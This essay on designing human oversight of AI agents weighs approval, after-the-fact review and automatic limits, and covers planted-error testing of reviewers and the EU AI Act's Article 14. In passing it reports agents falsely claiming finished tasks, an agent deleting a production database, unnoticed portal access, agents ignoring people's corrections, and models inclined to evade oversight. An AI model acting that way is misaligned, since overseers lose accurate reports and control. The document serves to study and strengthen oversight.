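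### Four premises behind the optimistic view

The argument that aviation overstates the difficulty of overseeing AI starts from a real difference: a company can make an agent wait, and nobody can pause a falling aircraft. To conclude that people can therefore prevent most harm, the argument needs some or all of these premises:

- Agents' actions can wait.
- Reviewers use the wait to review.
- Somebody notices the errors.
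- Somebody can undo the harm.

Approval before action works even when the action can't be undone, but it needs the other three conditions. With after-the-fact review, the action can go ahead immediately, but somebody has to notice the error while the harm is still reversible.

Many actions can wait for human review. A code change can sit in a branch, a credit assessment can sit in a draft folder, and an engineer can read an outage summary before relying on it. Other cases leave little or no time for review. Knight's router traded about 1,500 times per second, an intruder doesn't stop while an analyst reads an alert, and a grid's protective devices have to act within milliseconds. The Replit agent's deletion could have waited, but the only safeguard was a chat instruction to wait.

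The evidence that reviewers use the time is weaker. People at the software company in the coding study reviewed a falling share of pull requests, and experienced Claude Code users often approve every action automatically. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same option without the agent, but it is a reason to doubt that a person's approval reflects an independent decision. They also quote an AI company's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

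*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, warns that approval fatigue can set in long before anything visibly fails, so a company can lose effective review without knowing it.

Some kinds of error are easier to notice than others. A crashed computer or a failed test is obvious, but an agent's access to a Medicare portal went unnoticed for 54 days. Agents can also hide a failure by reporting success. Nannini and colleagues describe a study in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. An overseer who reads only such reports will find nothing wrong, however long the review lasts.

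Changes on a branch can be undone, and Lemkin's database could be restored, but Knight's trades could not be reversed, and neither can an agent's reading of a private file. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. A database backup provides one, but a customer who has acted on an agent's bad advice cannot return to one, even if the company deletes the message.

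The optimistic argument therefore works for code in a branch, where all four premises can hold. It fails for the Medicare portal, where nobody approved the access in advance and nobody could undo it. For most other agent work, whether the argument holds depends on how the company has set up the task, since the company can often choose whether to hold an action for review and whether to keep a backup.

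### Where pilots had the advantage

A pilot flies one aircraft, while Anthropic's staff oversee about 30,000 agents at a time. The agents' mistakes may not be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that companies start many agents from the same specification, so one flaw can appear in all of them. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, staff can expect about ten a day. If they all come from a single shared flaw, there will be no failures on about 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. The average is the same, but a team that can handle ten cases a day would need 100 days to work through the 1,000 failures.

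The MCAS pilots faced a confusing cockpit, but the confusion came from one faulty sensor. When agents work together, there may be no single mistake to find. Each agent can take a reasonable step and the combination can still do harm, and the records that would explain it are spread across several agents' logs.

Airline pilots are licensed, practise emergencies in simulators and fly in pairs. Few people who review agents have anything comparable. Some are programmers who approve commands between other tasks. When an organisation automates most of the work, reviewers also have fewer chances to learn it. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

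The pilots also had a standard procedure and a standard alarm, the stick shaker, whose meaning every 737 pilot knows, although it pointed to the wrong problem. AI companies, by contrast, grade alerts on their own scales, and OpenAI's monitor gave some escapes a lower severity than the company expected. Pistillo and colleagues note that users can also change which categories of action some automatic classifiers block.

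Finally, an agent can keep acting while people study what it has done. MCAS did this too, but it could only repeat one movement, whereas an agent whose first route is blocked can look for another. Pistillo and colleagues describe the time until people respond as a temporary, unintentional handoff, in which the company has in effect given the agent control.

Telling an agent that it is wrong doesn't always stop it either. The Gradient Institute recounts a 2025 incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude model asked to look it up created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search. The observers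 had detected and understood the error, but they needed a control that worked without the agents' cooperation.

### A rule for choosing the form of oversight

Approval delays every action, including the good ones, whereas after-the-fact review delays none. So it makes sense to let an agent act first when people can reliably find and reverse its mistakes, and to make it wait when they can't. The slack formula then gives a rule for each type of action:

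| Type of action | Form of oversight | What the company has to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Its harm is reversible and people detect it quickly | After-the-fact review | Detection, diagnosis and repair all fit into the time for which the harm stays reversible |
| Its harm is irreversible, but the action can wait | Approval before action | The queue and the review fit into the permitted wait, and reviewers catch planted errors |
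| People are too slow to approve it or repair the harm | Advance limits and automatic stops | The worst outcome within the limits is tolerable, and the stop works in tests |
| None of these works | No delegation to the agent | Nothing, because the agent doesn't get the task |

The rule applies to each action because one agent may take several types of action. If a coding agent can edit a branch and delete a live database, the edits need review afterward and the deletion needs approval beforehand.

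When actions can wait but are too numerous for anyone to approve one by one, the company can ask a person to approve something larger, such as a parent order with a price limit. This is a form of advance limit, and it works only if software blocks any action outside what the person approved.

*Regulating AI Agents* objects that an automatic kill switch needs a trigger, so somebody must anticipate what will go wrong, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. This is a strong objection to a stop that looks for a particular kind of misbehaviour, but a weaker one to a limit on quantity. Knight's $2 million position limit would have stopped the orders if the firm had connected it to the router, even if nobody had heard of Power Peg. A company that can't list the ways an agent might fail can still cap how much money it spends, how many files it deletes and how many messages it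 sends.

There are reasons to involve a person besides time and reversibility. The Gradient Institute would also have people review actions that are unusual or that the system has low confidence in. Nannini and colleagues want the level of oversight to depend on the particular case as well as its type. If an agent uses a credit score to decide on a loan, for example, an applicant close to the cut-off should get a closer look than one far above it. They say no existing software for controlling agents meets this requirement. They also want the controls to be outside the agent, since training can leave a model with a tendency to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it.

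A company should not delegate an action to an AI agent when a single mistake could do intolerable harm before anyone can respond. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to disconnect servers during a cyberattack. The server that runs the intensive-care monitors can't stay connected for an hour while staff deliberate, but disconnecting it by mistake could kill a patient within minutes. Capping the number of disconnections wouldn't help, because a single one could be fatal. The hospital would do better to separate those monitors from the rest of the network beforehand, so that nobody has to make the decision in a hurry.

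### An agent that drafts, approves and sends payments

Suppose a company pays 400 invoices a day and wants one agent to draft, approve and send the payments. Drafting needs little oversight because a wrong draft costs nothing until the payment is sent, so an employee can check a sample of drafts afterwards.

The agent should not approve its own drafts. Organisations have long barred the person who starts an important transaction from also authorising it, and the Gradient Institute recommends extending this practice to agents. A second agent built on the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, so either a person or software with fixed rules should approve the drafts.

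Sending is the irreversible step if payments settle at once. Most invoices can wait a day, so the rule requires approval. But at six minutes each, 400 approvals take 40 hours, which is a full day's work for five people. A company with one reviewer has to reserve approval for the payments that need it most. If 40 of the 400 go to new accounts or exceed €5,000, reviewing those takes four hours, which leaves the reviewer time to investigate and to handle extra payments on busy days.

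The other 360 payments are each at most €5,000, go to accounts the company has paid before, and can't total more than €120,000 a day. The software adds up payments to the same supplier, so the agent can't get around the €5,000 limit by splitting a large invoice. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the company can usually get the money back or deduct it from the next bill, so it is reasonable to review these payments after they are sent. An employee checks them the next morning, and the daily allowance renews only after the check. Otherwise, a fault that began on Friday could let the agent send three days' worth of money by Monday.

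All of this fails if the agent can edit the list of known accounts, because it could then list a fraudster's account as a regular supplier's. Changing a supplier's bank details may therefore be the riskiest action in the task, even though the change itself moves no money. An employee should have to approve it after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

### Testing how long people take

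Boeing took its four-second assumption from guidance that had no known research behind it. A company that assumes its reviewers will stop an agent within an hour can test this by planting errors in the reviewers' ordinary work and timing their responses.

Pistillo and colleagues cite two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples, without knowing the correct results, or face sanctions. Both tests take place during normal work, so staff face the usual boredom and queues.

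A test of people who oversee agents needs the same realism. It should use the employees who normally do the reviews, at the hours they normally work, with the kind of competing alerts Boeing left out of its simulator. The clock should start when the agent makes the planted error and run until the agent has actually stopped, because a stop command may not work. Software has to keep the error from doing real damage.

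The Gradient Institute proposes a way to measure how much a heavy workload weakens review. Someone first judges a set of past cases with as much time and help as they need. Reviewers then judge the same cases at their usual workload, and the errors they miss are a measure of the gap between normal and careful review. To measure understanding separately, the institute suggests giving reviewers a completed task and asking them to reconstruct what the agents did, why, and where someone could have intervened. The time they need for an accurate answer is an estimate of how long it takes to understand the agents' work.

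A few planted errors prove little. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance that reviewers catch all of $n$ errors is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $p$, a company therefore needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a single miss. For a miss rate below 1%, that is about 300 tests. For the limit of one in a thousand that Sherry and Bashatah use, it is about 3,000. At ten tests a week, the first takes 30 weeks and the second almost six years. When a mistake would be disastrous, a company can rarely gather enough evidence to rely on human review alone, and it needs another safeguard that fails for different reasons.

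The test should also cover the whole path from the agent to the reviewer. Suppose a company plants 200 errors. Its monitor flags 160, an automatic filter passes 80 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers catch 60. They catch 75% of the errors that reach them but only 30% of those planted. Pistillo and colleagues propose the second figure, the end-to-end catch rate, as a measure of oversight, together with the full response time.

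Tests with planted errors probably make detection look better than it is, because reviewers and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test, and because planted errors tend to resemble errors that somebody has already thought of. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in real agent records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. It found no public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Apollo has an interest in such testing because it does this kind of work, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the companies' own reports.

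Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to draw up common measures for companies to report on, and independent examiners to check the results. They also want companies to name the decisions that only people may authorise, such as large training runs, and to report how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. Independent access would matter because voluntary arrangements have limits. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive outside assessment so far.

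### Setting a limit on reviewers' workload

Planted errors can also show how much work a reviewer can handle. Suppose a company tests the same reviewers at three speeds, and one request in 100 is genuinely bad:

| Requests per hour | Planted errors caught | Bad requests approved per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 90% | 1 |
| 40 | 60% | 4 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't set the limit by how fast people can click. Going from 20 to 40 requests an hour doubles the output but quadruples the share of bad requests that get through, so the reviewer approves eight times as many bad requests an hour. The company might set the limit at 20 and admit only about 16 an hour, so that uneven arrivals don't create a long queue.

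The Gradient Institute recommends setting separate limits for different levels of risk and tracking how often reviewers override the agent or pass a case to someone more senior. A sudden fall in either rate could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its work. Planting errors for reviewers to catch helps distinguish between the two.

Time and a manageable queue aren't enough if the reviewer can't act on a correct diagnosis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes approval as largely a formality unless the reviewer has good evidence and enough time, and is allowed and able to change what happens. For the Gradient Institute, being able to intervene includes the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, reverse actions that haven't taken full effect and switch to manual operation. An employee who has to wake a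 manager before pausing an agent takes longer to act than the company may think.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

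- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The EU's human oversight duty for high-risk AI systems doesn't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, still summarises the duty as designing high-risk systems to allow human oversight.

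The article doesn't set a response time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. On that reading, slack matters a great deal, because someone who always learns of an action after its harm is permanent can't usefully override it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a pause for approval before high-risk actions as a direct way to comply, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer meets the letter of the article and defeats its purpose. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) agrees that a person who approves everything without judgment isn't overseeing the system.

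Limits set in advance may also count as oversight under Article 14, though no authority has settled the question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight which anticipates problems is compatible with the article, and that providers may have to design for it if reacting to problems isn't effective enough. This approach would suit a task like isolating laptops, where reacting takes longer than the attack.

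Some actions an AI agent takes are irreversible, such as emailing outsiders, moving money, changing a live database or releasing code to users. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing such actions afterward is not enough if the provider's risk assessment finds that they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case, they say, the system also needs a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action, and an undo function where one is feasible.

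The argument about timing is hard to dispute, because if an agent's action causes permanent harm immediately, a later review cannot prevent it. But the condition about risk narrows the conclusion considerably. A company that loses €30,000 to a fraudulent invoice may have no way to recover it, but the loss probably doesn't harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. And a confirmation prompt provides review before the action only if the person who answers it reads it.

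The article also leaves out many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* stresses that agents aren't automatically high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants and some systems in critical infrastructure. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk, but an accounting agent is if it assesses whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 would therefore impose no duty for most of the agents in the table above.

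The act divides duties for high-risk systems unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the act doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine a similar imbalance in the rule on automation bias, which requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still miss an error.

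Nannini and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. Boeing's official came close to treating pilots this way when he described the trained pilot as the backup for MCAS. Measuring response time would protect reviewers as well as the public, because it would show whether the job was possible.

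### When the delay is worth it

Approval is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs. If $p$ is the chance that an action is wrong, $d$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $L$ the loss from an error, approval pays for itself when

$$p \times d \times L > \text{cost of review} + \text{cost of delay}.$$

In the payment example, suppose that six minutes of an employee's time cost €4 and a day's delay costs €1. Reviewers catch 80% of errors, and a wrong payment is lost in full. If one payment in 1,000 to a known account is wrong, approval is worth its cost above

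$$\frac{€5}{0.001 \times 0.8} = €6{,}250.$$

The company's €5,000 limit is therefore slightly cautious. For new accounts, if one payment in 100 is wrong, the threshold is €625. The company should still check smaller payments to new accounts, because a fraudster who learned of the exemption would send many invoices for €600. The formula also treats errors as independent. A flaw that affects every payment at once could cost far more than the average suggests, and the daily cap is there to limit the loss.

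Waiting for human review can also do more harm than the review prevents, as when an intruder reaches a second computer before an analyst can approve the response. Whether to require approval then depends on how the mistakes the software would make without review compare with the damage the attacker would do during the wait.

*Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. The pressure to drop oversight grows as agents get faster. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits its speed. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 20 are human review. If agents do the other 80 hours' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours and review makes up 71% of it. If they do it 100 times faster, the project takes just under 21 hours and review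 makes up 96%. Halving the review would have shortened the original project by a tenth, but it shortens this one by almost half. The review is at least as useful as before, and may be more so, because the agents produce more unchecked work.

Companies can shorten the delay to a task without shortening the review. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. Suppose an agent has ten one-hour steps, and the third needs an approval that takes eight hours. If everything stops, the task finishes eight hours late. If five of the remaining steps don't depend on the third, the agent can do them during the wait and finish only three hours late.

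The information behind an action can go out of date while the action is held for review. A supplier may cancel an invoice, or another agent may already have paid it. Nannini and colleagues would therefore have the software check every dependent step against current data before the agent resumes. If the amount or the account has changed, the reviewer approved a different payment and needs to review it again.
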